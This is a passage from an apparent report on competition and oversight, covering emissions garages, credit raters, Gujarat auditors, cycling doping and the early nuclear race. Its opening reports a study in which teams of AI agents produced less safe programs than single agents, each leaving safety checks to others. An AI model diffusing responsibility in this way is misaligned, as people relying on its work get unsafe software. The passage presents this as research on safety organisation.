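The safety lead had a duty to check the whole program and permission to change anyone's work. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager didn't reliably work either. It concentrated the decision but left the manager dependent on someone else noticing the problem. Group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The people playing firms in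 Fonseca and Normann's experiment had gained more consistently from talking, but they already knew what they wanted and only needed to agree on it.

The results were less clear when the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The team using Mythos Preview was 3 points less safe than the single agent, while teams using the other models were 12 to 17 points less safe. Naming a safety lead did not always help by itself, but combining the lead with a safety document nearly closed the gap for every model except one. Differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

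The study covers only Claude models working on short tasks, and its teams had no rivals or prize, so it can't show whether a safety lead would survive pressure from a competitor. But it identifies a problem that merging several AI companies wouldn't remove. A merger would end the race between them, but it would also create a larger organisation in which each group could assume that another was checking for danger.

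## Vehicle inspectors, credit raters and pollution auditors

An outside inspector might catch a danger that everyone inside an organisation has left to someone else. But inspectors often compete for business too. If the people being inspected choose their inspector, leniency attracts customers, and inspectors may race to lower their standards. Economists have studied such races among garages, credit rating agencies and environmental auditors. These businesses divide up customers instead of competing for a single prize, so the hope of winning everything can't explain any drop in their standards.

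### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Most of these garages also do repairs, and servicing one car can bring in more than $2,000 a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

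The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Its measure of competition was the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage (about two city blocks), which averaged 1.6. It compared cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage, year and neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that with each extra rival, about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail passes instead.

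Higher pass rates might have an innocent explanation, such as mechanics in busy areas learning from each other how to fix cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at which garages and cars the effect came from:

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |
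| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Luxury cars | About zero |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

Cheating is easier on the older cars. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can erase the faults stored there, but this leaves several indicators missing until the car has been driven for a while. A car built before 2001 can pass with two indicators missing, while a newer car can pass with only one. The rest of the table fits the same explanation. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, a garage that tests only police cars has no customers to lose, and a new garage has to take its customers from somebody else. New garages with no rival nearby were stricter than established ones.

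The first rival raised pass rates the most, and they kept rising until about the fifth or sixth. This happened even though the state had authority over every garage. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 checks, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The study is good evidence that competition lowers standards, but not that removing a few competitors would restore them. Earlier research on an older kind of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. If cheating was nearly as common on the newer test, nearby rivals account for only a small part of it. A garage with no rival within two blocks still has to please its customers, because they can drive a little further.

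### A third large credit rater

Credit rating agencies grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, by how likely the borrower is to repay. The grades run from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are called investment grade, and the rest junk. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, while investors see it for free. Companies want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply, and because many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds.

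Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated credit rating in the United States, and officials hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch's share of ratings grew by very different amounts. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport. Ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous where Fitch's share grew more. A rise of 14 percentage points in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when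 Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances. Heavily indebted firms, which depend most on their ratings, benefited most.

The ratings also became less informative. Junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch had 13% of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31%. This comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because it doesn't adjust for the year. The paper's coefficients imply that the default rate rose from about 0.3% to 0.5% for investment-grade firms and fell from about 2.4% to 1.0% for junk-rated firms. The fall could mean that Fitch's share was high in years when few companies got into trouble. But after Becker and Milbourn adjusted for the year, the industry and each firm's accounts, the link between ratings and defaults was still almost two thirds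 weaker where Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming industries, or where a firm's accounts were a bad guide to default. This is evidence against the possibility that Fitch expanded in industries where ratings were already poor. Some doubt remains, because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random and the sample contains fewer than 200 defaults.

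They think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An accurate rating may annoy a client now, but it earns trust that brings in business later. Suppose an agency can make an extra $3 million by inflating its ratings, but will lose half its future profits when investors find out. If those future profits are worth $10 million, cheating costs $5 million and the agency stays honest. If a new competitor halves those future profits, cheating costs only $2.5 million and becomes worthwhile. Investors are also slow to find out, since an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the final repayment is due.

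A firm with a secure position has more to lose from a scandal, which is a good reason to have few racers. The same worry has come up again in private credit, meaning loans that investors make directly to companies. Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports fears that a rapidly growing number of small rating agencies are understating the risk of the loans that insurers hold.

Not every newcomer has had the same effect as Fitch. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

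### When a new rater is stricter

Insurance companies are also rated on how likely they are to be able to pay claims. For most of the twentieth century, almost all of these ratings came from one agency, A.M. Best. Its position weakened after a series of insurers failed, and S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, found that S&P was stricter than A.M. Best had been.

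When both agencies rated the same insurer, they agreed 57.7% of the time. S&P gave the lower rating in 38.3% of cases and the higher one in 4.0%. Until 1998, the insurers that sought ratings from S&P had an average risk of failing within a year that was 56% lower than that of the insurers Best rated, yet the two agencies' average ratings were about the same. After allowing for stronger insurers' tendency to seek a second rating, Doherty and colleagues estimated that S&P's standards were 0.43 of a grade higher than Best's on a four-grade scale.

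Insurers chose to pay for these stricter ratings because Best's grades were broad. Two insurers might share the top grade even though one had a 0.1% risk of failure and the other 0.3%. Customers who couldn't tell them apart would treat both as a 0.2% risk. The safer insurer would pay for a second rating to stand out, but only if the weaker one couldn't get it too, so a new rating agency can make money by setting stricter standards.

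Best may have responded to the competition by giving customers more information. In 1992 it split its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+, and split B+ the same way. Insurers in the new top grade had an average failure risk of 0.18% a year, against 0.27% for those left in A+. Doherty and colleagues caution that this isn't conclusive evidence of a response to S&P.

In both markets the company being rated paid the agency, so payment alone can't explain why S&P's arrival went so differently from Fitch's. Doherty and colleagues note two differences: S&P was the second agency in its market while Fitch was the third, and no regulation required insurers to have a rating, while rules about bonds often refer to ratings. The second difference may matter more. If a pension fund just needs a bond rated investment-grade, a rating from a lenient agency will do. A company buying insurance wants to know whether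 its claims will be paid, and brokers often refused to recommend an insurer that Best rated below A−. Competition seems more likely to raise standards when the people who rely on an inspection want it to be accurate and can choose whom to deal with.

### When investors pay the rater

Another way to make ratings stricter is to have investors pay for them. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, works this way. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, studied how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones began rating it too.

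The study covered 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary. Xia compared S&P's ratings with a standard model's estimate of each firm's default risk. After Egan-Jones began covering a firm, S&P's rating became three times as responsive to that risk. Investors also reacted more strongly when S&P downgraded a firm, which suggests that its downgrades contained more new information.

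S&P changed its behaviour only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. If S&P had been copying a better-informed rival, it should have followed the higher ratings too. It seems more likely that S&P feared the embarrassment of missing a problem that another agency had already published. Garages in New York don't face that embarrassment, because nobody retests the same car on behalf of the people who breathe its fumes.

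Fitch and Egan-Jones each gave the incumbents one more competitor, but the incumbents' ratings became worse after Fitch expanded and better after Egan-Jones arrived. This is some of the best evidence that it matters who pays the inspector. The comparison is imperfect because Egan-Jones was much smaller than Fitch and didn't choose which firms to rate at random. But something similar happened in China after a new agency, China Bond Rating, began operating in 2010 on a mixture of investor payments and a public-utility model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry and credit rating*, found that the established agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, then inflated their ratings less.

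Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. A generous rating suits investors who want these bonds but must set aside extra capital if the rating is low. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that issuers pay and found that neither system consistently gave stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones may therefore have improved the market mainly by checking S&P's work, though its own ratings were no better.

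Agencies that investors pay also struggle to grow, because people who haven't paid can still benefit from the ratings. American agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Becker and Milbourn note that the industry switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Using a mathematical model, Bongaerts finds in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (2019) that this free-riding helps to keep investor-paid agencies from taking over the market, even though their ratings are more accurate. Some Chinese agencies are trying investor-paid ratings anyway, in pilot schemes that followed defaults by several companies with top ratings, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025).

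### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, controlled who chose the inspector, which none of the studies above could do. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from a private auditor. The auditor visits each factory three times a year and measures what comes out of its chimneys and waste pipes.

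Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. To keep auditors independent, the rules barred a factory from using the same firm for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to take away an auditor's licence for false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

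Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
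2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the factory. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, whatever the auditor reported.
3. Engineering colleges took fresh measurements to check 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

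Duflo and colleagues also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these factories, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, meaning that the auditor reported pollution within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, false passes were 80% less common, which would be about 6% of readings.

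About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment changed auditors' incentives by moving the power to hire and pay them from the factory to a central body. Some firms audited factories under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. The number of competitors didn't change either, since both groups of factories drew on the same pool of licensed auditors.

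The new system took away factories' right to choose their auditors, but it also brought higher pay, repeat measurements and, later, bonuses for accuracy, and Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depended on each other. If factories had kept the right to choose, auditors known for leniency would still have won more work, despite some risk of a check. If auditors had been assigned without any checks, a factory could have bribed whoever turned up. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because taking real measurements cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

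The Gujarat reforms had a far larger effect than the number of competitors did in the New York study. The reforms eliminated about four fifths of the false passes, while an extra garage nearby helped about one failing car in a hundred to pass. The studies measured different things in different countries, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a regulator worried about lenient inspectors would do better to take over hiring them than to reduce their number. AI companies that choose and pay their own outside safety auditors, as six have agreed to do, give those auditors the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's factories gave theirs.

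Before the experiment began, Gujarat's regulator already had the power to close a factory or have its electricity cut off, and it often punished violations when it had evidence of them. But it trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them. It had the problem Ostrom described in her example of the two herders, where an authority that can't tell who is cheating may be worse than none. Central hiring gave the regulator better information, which made its existing power more useful.

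Someone still has to choose the auditors, and that person has to want accurate reports. In the experiment, the researchers chose the auditors for only two years and had no stake in the factories. A permanent government office might be less impartial. Gujarat had brought in private auditors because a court thought the state's own inspections were failing to control pollution.

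## Doping in professional cycling

A central office that takes over inspection can have its own reasons to be lenient. Professional road cycling has a single authority, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), which for decades wrote the rules and ran most of the drug tests at big races. About 1,000 licensed professionals compete in teams for a few famous prizes, above all the Tour de France. Most professional riders in the 1990s probably took the same banned drug.

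In 2014 the UCI set up the Cycling Independent Reform Commission to find out how this had happened. Its *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015) drew on 174 interviews and the UCI's files.

### How EPO changed the race

Cyclists had taken stimulants for decades, but erythropoietin (EPO) helped them much more. This hormone makes the body produce extra red blood cells, so the blood carries more oxygen. It reached the sport in the late 1980s, and riders and doctors put the average gain in performance at 10% to 15%. A 1994 report estimated that 60% to 80% of professionals in Italy were using it, and some former riders put the figure above 90%.

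Marty and colleagues describe a typical story from those years. A gifted amateur turns professional and finds that riders he used to keep up with are now much faster. He soon realises that better training won't close the gap, so he can either dope or leave. The few who left usually had another option, such as a university degree.

Doping was an arms race in the strict sense, since riders doped largely to keep up with others who were doping. It was also dangerous because EPO thickens the blood, and some riders got up at night to pedal a stationary bicycle to keep their blood moving. One estimate links about 20 deaths of professional cyclists between 1987 and 1990 to the drug, though nobody has proved the connection. The UCI banned EPO in 1991 but had no test for it until 2001.

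In 1996 team doctors and managers begged the UCI to start checking riders' blood. From 1997, a rider whose haematocrit (the percentage of his blood made up of red cells) was above 50% couldn't race for 15 days. The UCI had originally wanted a limit of 53%, but the riders asked for the lower one. They were in a prisoner's dilemma, so they had good reason to want a rule that bound everyone.

The rule probably saved lives, because some riders had been racing at around 60%. But most riders' natural level was only 42% or 43%, which left plenty of room for EPO. Riders measured their own blood with centrifuges, or diluted it with salt water before a test. They took the rule to mean that "you could dope, but not too much." It also favoured riders with low natural levels. A rider with a natural level of 42% could raise it by 19% before reaching the limit, while one at 47% could raise it by only 6%.

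Police exposed the doping system before cycling's own authorities did. In 1998, officers at the Franco-Belgian border found 234 doses of EPO, along with growth hormone and testosterone, in a Festina team car. The Tour de France expelled the team, and a French court later established that Festina had organised its riders' doping.

The most successful team of the next few years was doing much the same. In 2012 the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) accused at least ten riders on Lance Armstrong's teams of systematic doping between 1998 and 2005. Armstrong had won the Tour seven times in those years. A motorcyclist had followed the race to deliver EPO to the team. Anti-doping bodies had tested Armstrong about 200 times, but USADA built its case with help from law enforcement and former teammates. It banned him for life and annulled all his results since August 1998, as *The Rise and Fall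 of the UCI Independent Commission* recounts. Some riders who testified against him were banned for only six months, and the Reform Commission thought the offences themselves could hardly justify the gap, according to Sky Sports' *Cycling Independent Reform Commission report* (2015).

### The doping game

*The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, 2004) models an athlete's choice whether to dope as a game between two equally good competitors. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) sets out the payoffs. The winner gets a prize *a*. A doped athlete always beats a clean one, and if both or neither dope, each has an even chance of winning. An athlete who dopes is caught with probability *r* and then loses *c*.

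Suppose the prize is 100, the penalty is 200 and the risk of detection is 10%, so that doping costs 20 on average. The first number in each cell is Rider A's payoff:

| | Rider B is clean | Rider B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rider A is clean** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **Rider A dopes** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

Doping raises a rider's chance of winning by half, whatever the other rider does. It is therefore worth *a*/2 and costs *rc*, so both riders dope whenever *a* is greater than 2*rc*. Changing the tests or the penalty gives these results:

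| Risk of detection | Penalty | What both riders do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | Dope | 50 |
| 10% | 200 | Dope | 30 |
| 20% | 200 | Dope | 10 |
| 30% | 200 | Stay clean | 50 |
| 10% | 600 | Stay clean | 50 |

Better testing here only makes the riders poorer until the risk of detection passes 25%, which is why Haugen warned that weak anti-doping work can leave athletes worse off than they would be with none.

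Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, found that a sense of fair play sometimes turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If guilt reduces a rider's payoff from doping against a clean rival by 40, that payoff falls to 40, and he does better to stay clean if his rival is clean. But he has to be more than 75% sure of that before staying clean is the better choice, and few riders in the 1990s could have been. Marty and colleagues found that once nearly everyone used EPO, riders stopped thinking of it as cheating, so the guilt that might have restrained them disappeared too.

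With more than two riders, the way prize money is divided affects how many dope. *The multi-player performance-enhancing drug game* finds that either everyone dopes or nobody does if prize money rises in equal steps from one place to the next. Suppose 20 equal riders compete for 300 and doping costs 20 on average. If the winner takes everything, doping spreads until 14 or 15 riders are doing it, because 15 dopers would each win 20 on average, which only covers the cost. If the money instead rises in equal steps from nothing for last place, doping gains a rider 15 on average, because it moves the rider up by half the field on average, however many others dope. Nobody dopes in this case because the gain is less than the cost.

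Spreading the prize money can therefore stop a doping race, but only if riders already face a real penalty for doping. When the UCI had no test for EPO, the expected penalty was close to zero, and dividing the money differently would have had little effect until someone made detection likely.

Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) describe models in which an organisation decides whether to test riders. The models predict that some doping will continue, because there would be little point in paying for tests if every rider were clean, but riders would start doping again if the tests stopped. The models still assume that the organisation wants to catch dopers.

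### A governing body that needed a star

Hein Verbruggen, who became president of the UCI in 1991, had a background in marketing. Income from television and the Olympics was growing quickly, and he understood that a celebrity rider would attract broadcasters and sponsors. Armstrong won his first Tour in 1999, the year after the Festina scandal. He had survived cancer, and as an American he opened a new market for the sport.

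Marty and colleagues conclude that the UCI saw doping as a threat to cycling's image and tried to contain it. The UCI limited the most dangerous abuse but made little effort to catch cheats. Tests came at predictable times, and some testers were fans who warned the teams. Riders did much of their doping outside competition, but only 2.5% of the UCI's 21,345 tests between 2002 and 2005 took place then. When the Italian federation tested young riders outside competition in 2003, more than half of the 80 samples were positive.

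Armstrong got special treatment:

- In 1999 he tested positive for a corticosteroid during the Tour, and the UCI accepted a backdated prescription.
- After he gave suspicious EPO samples in 2001 and 2002, the UCI didn't single him out for more tests. It asked a laboratory director to explain the EPO test at a meeting, which it didn't do for other athletes.
- In 2005 the newspaper *L'Équipe* reported that new analysis had found EPO in his samples from 1999. The UCI commissioned an "independent" report, and Armstrong's lawyer helped to write it.
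- In 2008 Verbruggen's successor, Pat McQuaid, let him return to racing 13 days earlier than the rules allowed. On the same day, Armstrong agreed to ride in the Tour of Ireland, where McQuaid's brother was project director. There is no direct evidence of a deal.

Armstrong also gave the UCI money for anti-doping work, including the price of a blood-testing machine. But Marty and colleagues found no evidence that he had paid to hide a positive test, and they don't suggest that the UCI's leaders knowingly let dopers carry on. Travis Tygart, the head of USADA, was harsher, saying that greed, power and profit had motivated those leaders. Verbruggen replied that most of the commission's account of his anti-doping programme was hearsay. The interviews were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check them. The account of the "independent" report is harder to dismiss because it relies on letters and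 successive drafts.

The UCI was still stricter than many other sports bodies. It was the first summer Olympic federation to use the EPO test, and it did so before the test had been validated by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets anti-doping rules for all sports. Its leaders complained that sports which hardly tested anyone could claim to be clean. The UCI had no rival within cycling, but it competed with other sports for viewers and sponsors. A federation that looked hard for cheats risked driving both away.

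### The biological passport

By 2007 tolerating doping was also losing the sport sponsors and television coverage. Spanish police had found more than 200 bags of blood in a raid on a doctor who treated cyclists, the winner of the 2006 Tour had failed a drug test, and German public television had stopped broadcasting the race live. The UCI hired a new head of anti-doping in 2006 and increased tests outside competition from 1,457 in 2007 to 6,473 in 2009.

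In 2008 it became the first international federation to introduce the athlete biological passport, a record of each rider's blood over time. The passport looks for the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. One of its main measures is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Another is the OFF-score, which compares haemoglobin with the percentage of red cells that are newly made:

OFF-score = haemoglobin (in grams per litre) − 60 × √(percentage of new red cells)

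A rider with 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% new cells scores 90. If he puts back blood he stored earlier, his haemoglobin might rise to 160. His body then makes fewer new cells, perhaps 0.5%, and his score rises to about 118. EPO lowers the score at first because it increases the number of new cells.

The passport uses a statistical model to work out what is normal for a rider from his earlier results, so it doesn't leave the gap that the 50% limit did. If three experts independently agree that his record points to doping, he can offer another explanation, such as illness or training at altitude. If the experts aren't convinced, the UCI can open a case even if no test has found a drug.

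In 2007, only three riders were convicted of blood doping. In the passport's first three years, tests found EPO or similar drugs in 26 riders, 20 of whom were tested because their passports were abnormal. Riders' blood values then became much more normal, and the passport caught fewer people. Experts told Marty and colleagues that blood doping had declined and that riders who still did it used smaller amounts. Some records had become suspiciously steady. One rider's doctor told him to put back no more than 150 to 200 millilitres of blood at a time, when 500 had once been common. Riders also believed that a small dose of EPO taken in the evening would be undetectable by six in the morning, when testers could next visit.

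Even so, smaller doses gave a smaller advantage, of perhaps 3% to 5%. If a doped rider in Haugen's game beats a clean one only 60% of the time, doping adds 10 to his expected winnings instead of 50, and a 5% risk of detection is enough to deter him when the penalty is 200. The passport could therefore make clean riding worthwhile without catching most dopers. Riders and officials widely agreed that a clean rider could now compete.

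### Who should run the tests

The UCI gradually gave up control of testing. In 2008 it created a separate body, the Cycling Anti-Doping Foundation, and the UCI's new leaders stopped interfering in the foundation's work after they took over in 2013. Professional teams supplied much of the foundation's budget and had seats on its financial board, which may have let them influence it. In 2021 the UCI handed its testing to the International Testing Agency, which works for many sports. The people being tested don't choose the tester, as with the central assignment of auditors in Gujarat.

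Cycling is good evidence for Bostrom's view that a race among many competitors may need an authority over all of them. Individual riders couldn't stop doping without falling behind, and their teams asked for a limit. The worst of the doping eased only after the UCI began to enforce its rules seriously. But the UCI had protected the doping race for years, while its income depended partly on the winners' popularity. Giving it more power in the 1990s would probably have helped it protect Armstrong.

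Other authorities did much to expose the doping. French, Italian and Spanish police could search cars and homes, which the UCI couldn't do, and USADA pursued Armstrong while the UCI disputed its jurisdiction. This arrangement resembles Ostrom's overlapping centres of authority more than a single ruler. The overlap also led to conflict so bad that, at one point, UCI and WADA employees weren't allowed to talk to each other.

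Nobody has a reliable figure for how many professional cyclists dope now. When Marty and colleagues asked people in the sport, one put it at about 20% and another at 90%, partly because they disagreed about what counted as doping. Many of the people asked suspected that riders were obtaining medical exemptions for drugs they didn't need. A low number of positive tests doesn't show that doping is rare, since careful users of small doses can pass. Riders could help scientists develop better tests by ticking a box that allows anonymous research on their samples, but in 2015 the box was empty on more than 95% of the forms.

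## The American nuclear monopoly and the race that followed

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Those four years are the clearest historical test of whether one power's lead discourages its rivals from racing or provokes them. No international body has ever governed the states that built nuclear weapons, although the United States proposed creating one in 1946.

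### Soviet work before Hiroshima

Soviet interest in the bomb began before any country had one. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway said that two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material, but the German invasion that June stopped their work. In October a spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, because German troops were advancing on the Soviet capital and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick.

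Stalin received further warnings, including information about German work on a bomb. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working in secret, and wrote to tell Stalin. In September 1942 Stalin restarted the research with the State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352* (1942), which gave scientists until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

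The Soviet atomic project progressed slowly. Holloway estimates that it employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. That May its leaders asked for only about 400 more at the main laboratory, even though Soviet spies were sending them details of the American bomb.

### The crash programme

The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree of the State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee of nine people under Beria. The committee had authority over research, uranium mining, factories and the bomb, and Beria took charge of the related spying. No other organisation could interfere in the work, or ask about it, without special permission.

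The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the western part of the country, yet Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

The United States had tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, had secured 97% of the world's known deposits, according to a talk by the historian Michael Gordin published by the Carnegie Council (2010). In August 1945 Soviet officials didn't know where they would get uranium. But few people had ever looked hard for it, because its main use had been in yellow pottery glaze. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany. Groves's control of the known supply probably delayed the Soviet bomb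 program but didn't stop it.

The American lead was smaller in practice than it looked. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, puts the American stockpile at nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Stalin knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs that there were only a handful. He didn't expect an American attack soon, but he worried that the United States would use the bomb to dictate the terms of the peace. He therefore tried to build his own as quickly as possible and, until it was ready, to show that he couldn't be intimidated.

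### One owner for the world's uranium

In March 1946, five consultants to the US State Department proposed ending the race by taking the dangerous work away from every country, including their own, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They did not expect the American monopoly to last, because the basic science was known all over the world and they thought other nations had an "overwhelming" incentive to develop atomic energy. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the men who chaired the committees behind it.

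*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and build safer reactors under licence. The consultants thought atomic war would remain a serious danger as long as nations competed in this field, and Acheson's committee doubted that inspectors alone could police national programmes. Under the proposal, any uranium mine run by a country would be illegal, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge what it was for.

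The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations (UN) on 14 June 1946. The consultants had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, as OSTI's *international control* recounts, and no country could veto it. The United States would eliminate its bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

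The Soviet Union replied five days later with its own proposal, and its negotiators later insisted that a ban on atomic weapons come first. Two days after the reply, the USSR Council of Ministers approved *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), a secret resolution on building Soviet versions of both American bomb designs. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin accepted the idea of permanent international inspection that autumn, but only within the Security Council system. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The vote also suggests why Stalin wanted to keep that veto, since majority rule would have left him with one reliable ally.

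The order of the steps gave him another reason to refuse. The historian Barton Bernstein explains why in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*. Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to inspectors early and trust the United States to share its secrets later. If the Americans had broken their promise halfway, the plan would have prolonged their monopoly.

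Suppose, with invented numbers, that Stalin valued a world without atomic bombs at 3, a world in which both countries had them at 2, and a lasting American monopoly at 0. If *p* is the chance that the United States would eventually keep its promise to give up its bombs, accepting the plan is worth 3*p* and refusing it is worth 2, so accepting is better only if *p* is above two thirds. But if Stalin preferred both countries having the bomb to neither having it, refusing would have been better even if he were certain that the United States would keep its promise.

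Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had understood that President Truman wouldn't give up the American ones. The Soviet project continued throughout the talks, which could mean that Stalin wanted the bomb regardless or that he didn't trust the United States, which was still making bombs. It is hard to found an authority during an arms race because the first country to stop is exposed until the others follow.

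### An early bomb or a late one

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Truman announced it on 23 September, after an American weather plane had picked up radioactive dust. The test surprised many people in Washington, but from Moscow's point of view it was late, because Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947.

Gordin explains why American forecasts were so poor. Forecasters had only two examples: the United States had built a bomb in three and a half years, and Germany had never built one. Their predictions for the Soviet Union ranged from two years to never. Groves, an engineer who thought engineering was the hard part, predicted 20 years, but he couldn't explain one of his main reasons, the uranium he had secured, because it was secret. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues tended to predict about five years. In September 1949 the Central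 Intelligence Agency (CIA) was still predicting that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1951 at the earliest.

The models earlier in the report generally assume that racers either know the size of a lead or know that they don't. In this case, the United States had an estimate of its lead, but the estimate was too long. A government that had planned to use that lead to be careful would have had much less time than it expected.

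### Whether the monopoly caused the Soviet bomb

The timing is the best evidence that the monopoly provoked the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb was a minor laboratory project before Hiroshima and became the country's top priority afterwards. In a passage that Carnegie Quarterly quotes, Holloway concludes that Stalin feared the American monopoly more than the bomb itself.

The Soviet Union had started work on a bomb before any monopoly existed. Gordin counts three starts, in 1940, 1943 and 1945. Britain also decided during the war to build a bomb. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted one even if Truman had told him everything in advance, because the bomb would still have affected the balance of power. Stalin expected another great war within 20 or 30 years, and he was also investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines.

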